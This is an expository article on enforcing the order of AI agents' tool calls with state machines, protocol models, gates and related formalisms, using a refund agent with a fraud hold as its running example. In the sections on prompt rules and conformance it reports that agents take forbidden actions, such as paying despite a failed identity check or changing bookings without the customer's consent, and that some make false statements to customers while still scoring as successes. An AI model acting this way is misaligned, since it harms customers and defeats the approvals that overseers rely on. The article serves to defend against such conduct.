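# Specifying an AI agent's permitted action sequences with state machines and protocol models

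## Tool calls, states and the order of actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions such as looking up a purchase, sending an email or refunding a customer. Many rules about these actions concern the order in which they happen. A shop may let its agent pay refunds only after a person has approved them, and an airline may let its agent change a booking only after the customer has agreed. Software engineers have long written such rules as state machines, which are formal models that list the states a system can be in and the events that may happen in each. A program can use a state machine to govern an agent by tracking the current state as the agent acts and refusing any action not listed for that state.

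Business tasks often have rules about the order of actions. The test suite *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) contains 555 simulated tasks from sales, customer support and similar fields, and 164 of them have an explicit ordering requirement.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema for its arguments. The model replies in prose or with a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given arguments. The developer's program extracts the arguments, runs the function (such as a database query or a payment) and sends the output back with the conversation so far. The program repeats this loop as long as the model's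 replies contain tool calls.

A tool call is only a proposal until a program carries it out, so another program, called a gate, can check each call before it runs. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, models the gate as a function of the tool, the arguments, the current state of the run and the policy in force. The function returns allow, deny or prompt, where prompt means asking a person first.

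A gate can only check calls that reach it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives the record of such a call after it has run, which is too late for a gate inside that program to block it.

### Why a list of permitted tools cannot express "only after"

The simplest policy for a gate is an allowlist, a set of tool names that the agent may use. An allowlist takes no account of what has already happened in the run, so a tool is either permitted at every step or at none. If a tool that pays refunds is on the list, the agent may use it before anyone has approved the refund, and removing the tool would block approved refunds too. Checking the arguments does not help, because the call that pays £40 on order 1182 can be identical before and after approval.

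*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gives a minimal example of a policy that depends on the order of actions, in which the agent must read the inbox before sending an email. The gate denies the email at the start of the run and permits the same email once the agent has read the inbox.

They also estimated how much less protection the coarser kind of policy gives. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether the policy still allows any series of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across 32 software applications, the Sapien policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, against 32.4% for allowlists. The gap was narrower on the short tasks of AgentDojo, another benchmark, at 93–95% against 83–87%. These differences cannot be attributed to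 order alone, because the Sapien policies, unlike the allowlists, also restricted the arguments of calls.

### Events, traces and machines

Stating an order rule exactly requires a few terms, most of which belong to the theory of concurrent programs. In that field, *A Model for Communicating Sequential Processes* (Hoare, 1981) describes a process by the traces of its possible interactions with its environment.

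An event is anything the machine must react to: a tool call, a tool's result, a user's message, or a human's decision. The alphabet is the set of event types that a specification can distinguish. If the alphabet has a single symbol for "payment", no rule written in it can treat large payments differently from small ones. A trace is the ordered record of events in one run, without the time between them. One trace is a prefix of another if the second begins with the first. Prefixes matter because a gate must decide on the next call during the run, when only the beginning of the trace is available.

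A state machine consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them when events occur. Formally, it is a tuple (S, Σ, s0, F, δ), where S is a finite set of states, Σ is the alphabet of events, s0 is the start state, and F is the set of final states, in which the run counts as finished. The transition rule δ takes a state and an event and gives the next state, though it may be undefined for some pairs.

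*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library that holds agents to such machines, allows exactly those actions in a state for which δ has a value. (In *Concordat* an action may lead to several states, depending, for example, on the tool's return value. One next state is enough here.) If the model attempts anything else, the library rejects the call and leaves the state as it was. This convention of refusing whatever no rule permits is called default deny. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, for a gate whose policies are logical formulas over the history of the run instead of tables of states. Protocol models refine the idea by separating the events a machine refuses from those it ignores because it has no rules about them at all.

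### A refund agent in six states

Suppose a refund agent has five events. In V the agent verifies the customer's identity, in L it looks up the order, in P it proposes a refund, in A a human approves the proposal, and in R the agent pays. Each letter stands for a step that succeeded, so a failed identity check is not a V. V, L, P and R are tool calls. A is a human's decision, which the gate has to receive from the approver and not from the model.

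| State | What has happened | V | L | P | A | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 (start) | nothing yet | s1 | | | | |
| s1 | identity verified | | s2 | | | |
| s2 | order looked up | | s2 | s3 | | |
| s3 | refund proposed | | | | s4 | |
| s4 | refund approved | | | | | s5 |
| s5 (final) | refund paid | | | | | |

Each cell gives the next state, and an empty cell means refusal. Whoever writes the specification fills in only six of the 30 cells, and default deny covers the other 24.

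The machine permits only four of the 5^5 = 3,125 possible sequences of five events. The first event has to be V and the second L, which leaves three events from s2. The agent can keep looking things up (VLLLL), look up twice more and then propose (VLLLP), or look up once more, propose and get approval (VLLPA). Only VLPAR, in which the agent proposes immediately and gets approval, completes a refund. An allowlist that permits VLPAR has to include every tool in it, so it also permits the other 3,124 sequences, including RRRRR.

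VLLLL, VLLLP and VLLPA are unfinished, but each is a prefix of a longer sequence that ends in payment. Tiffany and colleagues define their run-time test in terms of prefixes. The gate permits a call only if adding it to the trace so far gives a prefix of some sequence that the policy admits. For the refund machine, this is equivalent to checking for an entry in the table, because every state has a route to s5. In a machine with a dead end, the two tests would give different results.

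The entry that leads from s2 back to s2 makes the permitted set infinite. VLPAR, VLLPAR, VLLLPAR and so on all complete a refund, and nobody had to list them. The completed refunds can be written as the regular expression V · L⁺ · P · A · R, where L⁺ means one or more lookups. Tiffany and colleagues write their policies as regular expressions and compile them into automata. There are 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten events, and the machine still permits four of them.

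The machine stores no history beyond its current state. State s2 is the same after one lookup as after forty, and it does not record which order the agent looked up, so the table cannot require the payment to be for that order.

The table also contains choices that a shop might regret. Once the agent has proposed a refund, it cannot look at the order again, because s3 has no entry under L. The table also has no event for a human rejecting the refund. Sikaroudi's example of a refund agent has two final states, "refunded" and "denied", and a failed identity check leads directly to "denied".

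### A rule in the prompt, a gate, a workflow

A developer can apply the refund rule in very different ways, and the table looks the same in all of them.

The usual way to enforce an ordering rule, such as "do not pay before approval", is to write it into the prompt. According to Sikaroudi, almost every deployed agent framework does this, giving the model all its tools at every turn and relying on it to use them in the right order. The rule is then one of many texts that influence the model. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long written policies, reports that this influence fades over turns and tool calls, and that agents frequently carry out a required check and then act against its outcome. The refund agent, for example, might run the identity check, get a mismatch, and pay anyway. In Sikaroudi's experiments, though, agents followed a confirmation rule in the prompt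 when simulated customers were cooperative, and broke it when the customers were impatient.

With a gate, the model still chooses the next call, but a separate program checks that choice against the current state and refuses R in every state except s4, whatever the model writes. Sankar and colleagues treat every proposed call as untrusted data and take their facts from a snapshot of the database and a journal of earlier events, so the model cannot get a payment past the gate by claiming that the customer has agreed. They prove that the gate allows only calls that the formal policy permits. This gives a practical guarantee only if every call with consequences passes through the gate and the gate's information about the environment is correct.

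Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A refund workflow would verify, look up, propose, wait for approval and pay, and might use a model only to settle the amount or write the message to the customer. It needs no gate to enforce the order, because code chooses every step. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted.

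By that standard the refund machine is almost a workflow. Only s2 permits more than one event, so the model can choose the next event only there, though it also chooses the arguments, what to say to the customer, and whether to continue. A machine for an agent with twenty tools can allow many different sequences of actions and still rule out every one in which payment comes before approval.

### Conformance and task success

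Conformance means that a run obeyed the rules, task success means that it did the job, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the shop owes the customer a refund, and an agent without a gate produces the trace VLPR, skipping the approval. The right amount reaches the right account, so the run passes a test that only compares the final account balances with the expected ones. An agent that produces VLLLL instead breaks no rule but never issues the refund.

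Both cases are common in measurements. Banerjee and colleagues ran sixteen systems on 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions. The systems broke no prohibition in 91.2% of trials, but they both obeyed the prohibitions and met the task's other requirements in only 66.8%. An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition, so the first figure alone is a poor measure of how good a system is.

Agents can complete a task while breaking its rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, had scored as successes. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of them contained violations, which the paper calls "corrupt success". Those violations include false statements to the customer and ignored preferences as well as forbidden actions, and another language model did the judging. *Willful Disobedience* (2026)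 reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. That figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because it includes violations of form, such as sending text and a tool call in the same message. Sikaroudi's figure is smaller but closer to the refund case. In one set of runs, the agent changed bookings without the customer's required "yes" in 13 tasks, and τ-bench gave full marks to 8 of them.

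The numbers also depend on what counts as a breach. If the agent tries R in s2 and the gate refuses, one can count the run as conforming because no forbidden payment took place, or as a breach because the agent tried. Banerjee and colleagues count a prohibited attempt as a failure even when the tool rejects it, so their figure measures the agent's behaviour. Sankar and colleagues report the forbidden calls that executed, which measures the agent and the gate together. A working gate brings that count to zero more or less by definition, but so would a gate that refused every call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) addresses this by first requiring its enforcement software to pass conformance tests, and only then using a benchmark to measure how much useful work the agent still completes.

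## Protocol models: machines that accept, refuse or ignore events

Suppose the shop's fraud team wants to stop payments to a customer while it investigates. A hold can begin or end at any point in a refund, so a single table would need each of its six states twice, once with the hold off and once with it on. Anyone who later changed the refund rules would have to change both copies. Protocol Modelling avoids this duplication by giving each rule its own small machine. A fixed rule then combines the machines' decisions about each event into one.

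McNeile and Simons designed the method in *Protocol modelling* (2005) for business software such as accounting, order processing and stock control. It derives from process algebra, the mathematics of how separate processes combine, and from the object life-cycle diagrams of the 1970s and 1980s, in which designers drew the states of an object, such as a bank account, and the events that move it between them. McNeile's doctoral thesis, also titled *Protocol modelling* (2016), later added the formal semantics.

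### What one machine does with an event

A protocol machine has a repertoire, the set of events it has rules about. It ignores events outside the repertoire and accepts or refuses those inside it, depending on its current state and stored data. Accepting an event usually moves the machine to a new state, though sometimes only the data change, as when a deposit raises a balance. Refusing and ignoring both leave the machine unchanged, but a refusal normally produces an error message for the sender, as McNeile, Roubtsova and van der Veer point out in *Protocol Models of Human-Computer Interaction*.

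A machine handles one event at a time and reaches a stable state before it takes the next. It can read other machines' data but change only its own. It is deterministic, so the same events with the same data always lead to the same decisions.

McNeile's introductory example is a bank account made of three machines. The first handles opening, deposits, withdrawals and closing, and keeps the balance. The second has only "close" in its repertoire and refuses it while the account is overdrawn. The third has only "withdraw" and tests the state that would result from the event, refusing any withdrawal that would take the balance below −£50. The second and third machines store nothing and compute their state from the balance when needed. Both ignore deposits, so a deposit only has to satisfy the first machine.

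### The composition rule

The rule for combining machines comes from Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), Hoare's process algebra. When an event arrives, every machine gets it, and the composite decides as follows:

- If any machine refuses the event, the composite refuses it.
- If all the machines ignore the event, the composite ignores it.
- Otherwise the composite accepts the event.

The result is itself a protocol machine, so it can be composed with other machines, and the order of composition does not matter.

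McNeile's thesis states the rule differently. Each step ends in "allow", "refuse" or "crash". The composite allows an event only if both machines allow it, crashes if either crashes, and refuses otherwise. Ignoring is not a separate outcome, because a machine ignores an event if it always allows the event and the event never changes its state. Crashes aside, both versions of the rule let the same events through, but they can differ on which of those events count as ignored. For example, if a machine permits calls to a read-only tool in every state, it accepts those calls under the earlier definition, because they are in its repertoire, but ignores them under the thesis's definition. This matters if a gate treats ignored calls differently from accepted ones.

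A machine crashes when its own computation fails, for instance because a rule needs a missing value. McNeile shows that turning each crash into a refusal makes any machine "robust", and that robust machines stay robust when composed. A gate should also turn crashes into refusals, since otherwise an error in the fraud rule might let the payment through.

### Adding a fraud hold to the refund agent

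The hold needs two new events: H, when the fraud team places a hold, and U, when it lifts the hold. Both must reach the gate from the fraud team's own system, not from the language model. The machine has two states.

| State | H (place hold) | U (lift hold) | R (pay) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clear | held | | clear |
| held | | clear | |

An empty cell means refusal, as before. The refund machine's repertoire is still V, L, P, A and R, so R is the only event in both machines' repertoires. The hold machine ignores V, L, P and A, which lets the agent keep verifying and proposing during an investigation. The refund machine ignores H and U, so the fraud team can act at any stage of the refund.

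After the trace V, L, P, A, H, the refund machine is in s4 and the hold machine is in "held". If the agent then tries R, the refund machine alone would accept it, but the hold machine refuses it, so the composite refuses it and neither machine moves. After U, the composite accepts the same call and the refund machine moves to s5. The approval survives the hold because the refund machine ignored H.

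The shop might want a hold to cancel the approval. The refund machine then needs an entry for H that leads from s4 back to s3, and an entry for H in every other state, most of which lead back to the same state. If H had an entry only under s4, it would be in the refund machine's repertoire, and the machine would refuse it in every other state. By the composition rule, the whole would refuse it too, and the fraud team could no longer place a hold before approval.

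The two tables have eight states and nine filled cells in total. A single machine with the same behaviour would need twelve states, one for each pair of states, and all twelve can occur. Its table would have 84 cells, 23 of them filled. The difference grows with each added machine, because merging machines multiplies their numbers of states instead of adding them. Composing the refund machine with ten two-state machines means writing 26 states, while a merged table could need up to 6,144. The gate never has to build the merged table, because it keeps one current state per machine and consults each machine whose repertoire contains the event.

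McNeile and colleagues describe a real Dutch system for searching links between bachelor's and master's programmes. A user can select a university and then a programme on each side. The conventional diagram has nine combinations of selections, while the protocol model has one three-state machine for each side.

The frozen account in McNeile and Roubtsova's *Programming in Protocols* closely parallels the fraud hold. While an account is frozen, one small machine refuses transfers out of it but ignores transfers into it, so money can still arrive. The machine can treat the two differently because each entry in its repertoire is a triple of the event type, the object's identity and the object's role. For a transfer from account 12345 to account 34567, the first account's machine has the entry (Transfer, 12345, Source) and the second's has (Transfer, 34567, Target). Every other account ignores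 the event, and no money moves if either of these two refuses it.

All this assumes that the machines handle events one at a time. McNeile describes what can happen otherwise when a withdrawal and a closure reach a bank account together. One machine finds the account in credit and allows the closure while another allows the withdrawal, leaving the account closed and overdrawn. Similarly, a gate that processed a payment and a new fraud hold at the same time could pay out despite the hold. Payments also take time, and McNeile models the start and end of anything with a duration as separate events. The shop would then have to decide whether a hold may arrive between them and, if so, what should happen.

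McNeile and Simons, in *Deontic Protocol Modelling*, add advisory machines for suspicious events that justify a warning but not a block. When an advisory machine of the "not allowed" type refuses an event, the sender gets feedback but the event goes ahead. In their example, a manager assigns another person to a project whose estimated cost exceeds its budget. The manager sees a warning, but the assignment still takes place. McNeile and Simons require an advisory machine's repertoire to lie within that of the binding machines, so advice can only concern events that some binding machine already covers.

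### What one machine reveals about the whole

For events that the specification already covers, a new machine can only add refusals. If the refund machine refuses R, the composite refuses R whatever the other machines do. If the refund machine accepts R, a new machine can make the composite refuse R by refusing it, or leave the acceptance unchanged by accepting or ignoring R.

The same reasoning extends to whole traces. Suppose the composite of M₁ and M₂, written M₁ ‖ M₂, accepts some trace. M₁ must have accepted every event in the trace that belongs to its repertoire, because one refusal would have stopped the composite. The remaining events did not change M₁'s state. Deleting them therefore leaves a trace that M₁ accepts by itself:

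traces(M₁ ‖ M₂) ↾ λ(M₁) ⊆ traces(M₁)

Here λ(M₁) is the repertoire of M₁, and ↾ means "keep only these events". McNeile and Roubtsova state the property in this form and use the term "local reasoning" for what it permits.

The sequence V, H, L, P, U, R is impossible in the composite. Deleting H and U leaves VLPR, which the refund machine does not accept because nobody approved the refund. A reader can establish this without reading the hold machine or any other machine in the specification. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent can ever pay before approval needs to read only one six-row table, and the answer still holds if the shop later adds thirty more machines.

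One can infer from the refund machine what cannot happen, but not whether a permitted refund will ever go through. A hold that nobody lifts blocks the payment permanently, even though each machine looks reasonable by itself. Local reasoning is also weaker for a machine that reads another machine's data. For example, the machine that governs closing a bank account shows only that closing requires a balance of zero or more. One has to look at the machine that keeps the balance to find out whether it can be negative at that point.

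### Tools that no machine covers

Suppose a developer gives the refund agent a new tool that deletes customer records, and nobody writes a rule about it. Every machine ignores the call, so the composite ignores it too. In the business systems McNeile and Simons designed the method for, an ignored event is harmless because only a machine that accepts an event changes anything. But here the tool deletes the records outside the machines, and the gate must still either run or block the call. If it runs every call that the composite ignores, it permits any call that nobody wrote a rule for. With only a machine whose repertoire is empty, which McNeile and Simons use as a harmless filler, such a gate would let every call through.

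Default deny is safer, but it has to be applied after the machines are composed. If each machine refused every event outside its own repertoire, the hold machine would refuse V, and no refund could begin. Each machine therefore has to ignore those events, and the gate then refuses any tool call that every machine has ignored.

The gate must use the declared repertoires to determine which events are ignored, not the behavioural definition in McNeile's thesis. Under that definition, a read-only tool that the specification deliberately permits in every state counts as ignored, so a default-deny gate would block it.

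The claim that new machines only add refusals is also limited to events that were already in some machine's repertoire. Suppose no machine mentions a tool that exports customer data, so the gate refuses every export. The fraud team then adds "export" to the hold machine and permits it only in the "clear" state. The team means this as a restriction, but it lets the agent export data whenever no hold is on. The condition that McNeile and Simons place on advisory machines suggests a remedy. The shop can list the tools it means to permit in one place and require the repertoire of every other machine to stay within that list, apart from events such as H and U that are not tool calls. The other machines then determine only when the agent may use the listed tools.

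None of this should apply to events that the gate only observes. A customer's message has already arrived by the time the gate observes it, so refusing it would achieve nothing. If no machine has a rule about messages, ignoring them is correct.

### UML protocol state machines, typestate and session types

McNeile and Simons borrowed the word "protocol" from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), the standard notation for software diagrams, whose protocol state machines show the order in which callers may invoke an object's operations. A diagram for a refund object might have an arrow labelled approve() from "proposed" to "approved" and another labelled pay() from "approved" to "paid". The version of the UML specification that McNeile quotes does not prescribe what happens if a caller invokes pay() on a proposed refund. An implementation may ignore, reject or defer the event, raise an exception,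 or stop the application.

McNeile attributes the gap to a confusion between conditions and constraints. A precondition is an obligation on the caller under a contract, and if the caller breaks it, the contract no longer specifies what the software does. A developer who has proved that callers always respect the preconditions can switch the checks off. A constraint in a protocol model is part of the specified behaviour, and its check has to stay on because people and programs, including language models, will keep presenting events at the wrong time.

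Typestate encodes the order of operations in a programming language's types, so the operations available on an object depend on its state. A program might represent a proposed refund by the type ProposedRefund, which has an operation approve() but no pay(). Calling approve() returns an ApprovedRefund, which does have pay(). Code that tries to pay a proposed refund fails to compile, so it never runs. This method suits code written before the run, but an agent's next call does not exist until the language model produces it. A gate therefore has to check it at run time, as Sikaroudi's *Concordat* does.

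Session types describe the order and content of messages between communicating parties. In an approval conversation, the agent's side could have the type "send a proposal; then either receive an approval and send a payment order, or receive a rejection and stop". The approver's side would have the matching type "receive a proposal; then either send an approval and receive a payment order, or send a rejection and stop". A type checker can confirm that the two programs are compatible, so that neither waits for a message the other will never send. A session type specifies which party sends and which receives each message, whereas a protocol machine determines whether an event may happen now, regardless of where it comes from.

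### Constraints on information instead of states

A state machine can fix more of the order than the rules require. The refund table requires V before L. If the shop only needs the identity check to come before payment, the agent could also look up the order first, or verify the customer while it waits for approval. Leaving repeated lookups aside, four orders would then be acceptable (VLPAR, LVPAR, LPVAR and LPAVR), but the table permits only the first.

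Declarative information protocols, which Singh, Chopra, Christie and others have developed since 2011, dispense with written states. Their authors specify which pieces of information each action needs and produces, and the order follows from that. In the style of Langshaw, one of these languages, the core of the refund could look like this:

- Verify(rid, customer)
- LookUp(rid, order)
- Propose(rid, LookUp, amount)
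- Approve(rid, Propose)
- Pay(rid, Verify, Approve)

The key "rid" identifies one refund. An action that names another can occur only after it, so Pay must come after Verify and Approve, while Verify and LookUp can occur in either order. Other clauses state which party may set which information and which actions exclude each other.

In 2026, Christie, Singh and Chopra's *Strabo* applied Langshaw to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents. The standard consists of data schemas, prose and examples. The paper models the checkout between a customer's platform and a merchant. The platform sends Create with the basket and the buyer's details, and the merchant answers Created or Failed. The platform can then send Complete, with the payment data, or Cancel.

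Writing the model revealed several assumptions that the standard does not state. The most important is that the platform waits for a response to each request before sending another. If a platform changes the basket and immediately completes the checkout, but the network delays the change, the merchant may process the completion first and place an order the customer did not intend.

Christie and colleagues then connected their platform agent to Google's sample merchant server through a proxy that translated between the two, and the agent completed checkouts. The agent took 97 lines of code and the proxy 163, compared with 915 for a similar client written directly for Google's interface. These figures exclude the library that enforces the protocol, so they measure only what a developer has to write to add one more protocol. They describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility. The example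 agent they print submits fixed sample data, and they mention having a language model choose among the permitted actions only as a possibility in principle.

The library computes which actions are currently possible and offers only those. A gate can get the same kind of information from a state machine, so the two schools differ less about run-time behavior than about what a person should have to write. Nobody has to draw the states of an information protocol, which are the sets of facts established so far.

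Composition answers much of the objection. The looser refund rule needs nine states in a single machine but only seven when split into two machines, with five for the chain L, P, A, R and two for a machine that refuses R until V has happened. Together, the two machines allow all four sequences, so the designer doesn't have to list them. A designer who draws one large diagram will still tend to impose sequences that nobody asked for. Sometimes the strict sequence is deliberate, and a shop may have good privacy reasons for not looking up orders before it knows who is asking.

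Information protocols have their own difficulty with anything that changes back. Langshaw lets an action set each piece of information only once, so a customer who changes the basket in the simple checkout model has to cancel the checkout and create a new one. An observer cannot distinguish this revision from a real cancellation. A more detailed version of the model adds a version number to avoid this problem. A fraud hold that goes on and off would presumably need something similar, whereas a state machine can represent it with two transitions.

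### Message sequence charts for several agents

A gate with one set of machines receives every event. When several agents run separately and exchange messages, each observes only its own part of the exchange. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language for this case. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram from telecommunications in which each participant has a vertical line and each message is an arrow between two lines. The developer writes one global workflow in this style, and the compiler derives a separate program for each agent, a step called projection. Calls to language models, tools and people appear as closed boxes with typed inputs and outputs. For every branch and loop, the developer names the one participant that decides it.

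Their introductory workflow has a planner, a human reviewer, an executor and an orchestrator. The planner writes a plan and decides whether the plan needs review. If so, the planner sends it to the reviewer, who sends a critique to the orchestrator. In either case, the planner sends the plan to the executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator.

If each agent is programmed to handle messages as they arrive, the executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. The orchestrator would then process the result before the critique, which the workflow does not permit. The derived programs prevent this with an extra message in which the planner tells the orchestrator which branch it took, so the orchestrator waits for the critique. Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs follow the global workflow and never deadlock, meaning they never all wait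 for one another. The Lean proof assistant has checked the proofs.

The guarantee covers only coordination, not the quality of a model's output, the correctness of a tool's result or the success of the task. It also preserves the order the developer wrote, even if that order is a poor one. In the introductory workflow, the executor does not wait for the reviewer, so it may finish carrying out a plan before the reviewer's objections arrive. A developer who needs approval first has to place execution after approval in the global workflow, and projection then preserves that order.

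This approach gives the language model less freedom than a protocol model does. The derived programs decide when each model runs and where its output goes, much as in the workflows that Anthropic distinguishes from agents, so a model cannot propose a step out of turn and there is nothing to refuse. Bollig and colleagues restore some freedom by letting a language model write the global workflow itself during the run. Any workflow that is syntactically valid and well typed is still free of deadlock. That guarantee does not ensure that the workflow includes a human approval, so a shop that used the method for refunds would still need a rule about payments that the model could not rewrite.

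## Refusing an illegal event or silently dropping it

Suppose the refund agent proposes a refund, then tries to pay it before anyone approves it. The machine is in s3, which has no entry for R, so the gate must not run the payment. A protocol machine refuses such an event and reports the error to the sender. A gate could also silently drop the call, keep it for later, turn it into a legal call or end the run. No money moves at that moment under any of these designs, but the agent gets very different information about what happened.

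### Five responses to an illegal event

| Response | What the gate does with the early payment call | What the sender can conclude | Whether the two sides agree on the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Stays in s3 and returns an error | The payment did not happen | They agree |
| Silently drop | Stays in s3 and reports no error | Possibly that the payment succeeded | They may disagree without knowing it |
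| Defer | Keeps the call and runs it after approval | Possibly that the payment succeeded, or failed | They may disagree until the call runs |
| Repair | Substitutes a legal call, such as a reminder to the approver | Possibly that its own call ran | They disagree unless the gate reports the change |
| Abort | Ends the run | The run is over, if it gets an error | They agree, but have to start again |

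The agent loop needs a result for every tool call, so a gate that silently drops a call still has to return something, such as an empty result. Many tools also return an empty result when they succeed, so the model may tell the customer that the money is on its way and close the case while the gate is still in s3, pending approval.

Deferral saves the agent from resending a call, but the waiting calls become part of the state, and the agent can't see them. If the customer accepts a voucher in the meantime and a manager then approves the old proposal, the gate pays out on a call that the agent made before the customer took the voucher. Repair has a similar weakness, because it relies on a guess about what the agent wanted.

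An abort restores agreement but loses the identity check, the lookup and the proposal. It also needs an error message, because a sender whose connection goes dead can't tell an abort from a network failure.

### What modelling languages do by default

An ordinary UML state machine, as opposed to the protocol state machines that McNeile criticised, discards an event when neither the current state nor a state enclosing it has an enabled transition for it. The UML specification does not treat this as an error. It also lets a designer list events that a state defers, which the machine keeps for later instead of discarding.

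The Specification and Description Language (SDL), an international standard for describing telephone systems and similar equipment, has the same effect through a different mechanism. Each SDL process takes signals from a queue. If the current state has no rule for the next signal, the process consumes it in an "implicit transition" that leads back to the same state. A designer who wants to keep the signal for a later state has to mark it with the "save" construct.

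Executable UML, a variant of UML precise enough to run as a program, has no such default. The designer fills in a table of states and events, and every cell must contain a next state, "event ignored" or "can't happen". "Event ignored" means that the machine silently drops the event, which differs from a protocol machine ignoring an event outside its repertoire. "Can't happen" records the designer's claim that the event never arrives in that state, so its arrival reveals a fault.

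The refund table has 24 empty cells. Under the UML and SDL conventions, all of them would mean "drop". In Executable UML, the designer would have to mark each one "can't happen" or "event ignored", and neither fits R in s3. Nobody can prove that a language model will never send R in that state, so "can't happen" is unjustified. With "event ignored", the model would get no notice that the event was dropped, so the cell needs a third entry meaning "refuse".

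Discarding unexpected signals made sense in telephony, where these conventions arose. A caller may hang up just as the exchange connects the call, so the two signals cross and the late one arrives unexpectedly even though neither side made an error. SDL signals are also one-way, so the sender isn't waiting for an answer. An agent that makes a tool call, by contrast, waits for the result and uses it to choose its next step.

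The default also determines what happens when the designer forgets something. Suppose the shop adds an event for a manager rejecting a refund, but nobody adds an entry for it under s3. If the machine silently drops unmatched events, the manager thinks the refund was rejected, but the machine is still in s3, and a colleague who approves the proposal an hour later releases the money. If the machine refuses unmatched events, the manager gets an error the first time anyone tries to reject a refund.

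### The argument for refusing

The argument for an explicit error has four premises:

1. An illegal event usually shows that the sender and the receiver disagree about the current state or about the rules.
2. If the receiver drops the event silently, the disagreement continues, and the sender chooses its next events on the basis of a wrong state.
3. The fault then becomes visible later and further from its cause, which makes it harder to find.
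4. Senders that make the mistake keep working, so the mistake spreads until other software has to accommodate it.

The claim about disagreement has exceptions. A language model may call the payment tool even when its context shows that the approval is missing. An error is still useful in that case because it explicitly records in the conversation that the payment failed.

The main modern statement of the claims about late discovery and spreading mistakes is *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document also known as RFC 9413. It replaced an earlier draft with "postel-was-wrong" in its file name, a reference to Jon Postel, the engineer whose advice to be tolerant shaped the early Internet. Thomson and Schinazi argue that a strict receiver gives developers of new software strong feedback that helps them find their errors quickly. They want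 the error message to go to whoever made the mistake, with enough detail for a developer to fix it. They credit the error frames of QUIC, a newer transport protocol, with improving the software that uses it.

In their account, mistakes spread because new software has to work with whatever people already run. If most existing programs enforce the rules, a new program that breaks them fails at once, and its developer fixes it. If most existing programs tolerate a violation, the new program works, and later developers have to tolerate the violation too. Both situations are stable, but in the second, the real standard is how deployed software behaves, including its errors.

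One of their examples comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS lets a client attach extensions to its opening message in any order, and some extensions are empty. Certain widely used servers closed the connection if the last extension was empty. Nothing in the standard justified this, but client developers had to learn about the bug and put a non-empty extension last.

This part of the argument assumes many independent programs. It is much weaker when a company runs one agent behind one gate and can quickly change both together. It regains its force when agents from many companies call the same merchant, as the Universal Commerce Protocol is meant to allow. The premises about hidden disagreement and late discovery require only one sender and one receiver.

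### The argument for tolerance

Postel wrote in a 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol that software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it receives, because people might interpret the specification differently. In its 1996 version of this principle, the Internet Architecture Board went further and advised developers, when in doubt, to "discard faulty input silently" unless the specification required an error message.

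Thomson and Schinazi distinguish three readings of this principle. They accept that software should survive defects in other software and that it should survive deliberate attacks. They dispute only the third reading, that software should tolerate input its specification does not cover.

There are also serious reasons for that kind of tolerance. Specifications always have gaps, and two competent developers may fill a gap differently. If each program rejects the other's reading, the two can't work together, and a working protocol is worth more than a perfect document. Thomson and Schinazi agree that tolerance helped the early Internet, but they say developers should now report the gap and change the specification. They limit this advice to software that people can update. Even so, the Board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the advice applied so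 widely.

Availability is a better argument, at least against aborting. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which networks they can reach. Routers often pass on attributes without checking them, so the neighbour that delivers a malformed update may not have caused the error. The original rule was to reset the whole session. Many operators instead had their routers take milder steps, such as treating the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted this practice and specified the action for each error.

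The BGP case is an argument against excessive penalties more than against strictness. Under the milder rule, a router still detects the error and responds in a defined way, but the damage is limited to the affected route. The equivalent for a gate is to refuse the one illegal call and let the run continue.

Receivers also need to tolerate unknown kinds of event, because otherwise nobody could add a feature until everyone had upgraded. This reason does not apply to an early payment, which is a known kind of event that arrives at the wrong time.

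### Unknown events and known events at the wrong time

TLS 1.3 requires silent dropping in some cases and refusal in others. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity. The server must ignore any extensions it does not recognise in the client's opening message, so clients can offer new features to old servers. But if a handshake message arrives out of order, the receiver must abort the handshake with an "unexpected_message" alert.

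AG-UI's *Processing Model*, a 2026 draft, makes a related distinction for AI agents. AG-UI is a protocol for streaming events from an agent to the application in which the user follows its work. Its developers have not ratified the draft, so the wording may change. Under the draft, an event of an unknown type must not end the run. The receiving application drops the event and should log a warning that names the type. It removes an unknown property from an otherwise valid event in the same way.

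The receiver must end the run if a known field has an invalid value, such as a number where a message identifier should be text. It may not repair, convert or ignore the value. According to the draft, an unknown event type probably comes from a newer sender, whereas a wrong value in a known field is a defect that would otherwise surface later and be harder to diagnose. In the draft's example, a receiver replaced an invalid "role" with a default only when the message arrived in one of two permitted forms, so the same bug went unnoticed in that form but ended the run in the other.

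The AG-UI rule covers malformed values, but a well-formed event can still come too early. The draft leaves the order of events to a later verification stage, which checks, for example, that a message opens before it continues and closes afterwards. In that section, the draft does not specify what happens when an event violates the order.

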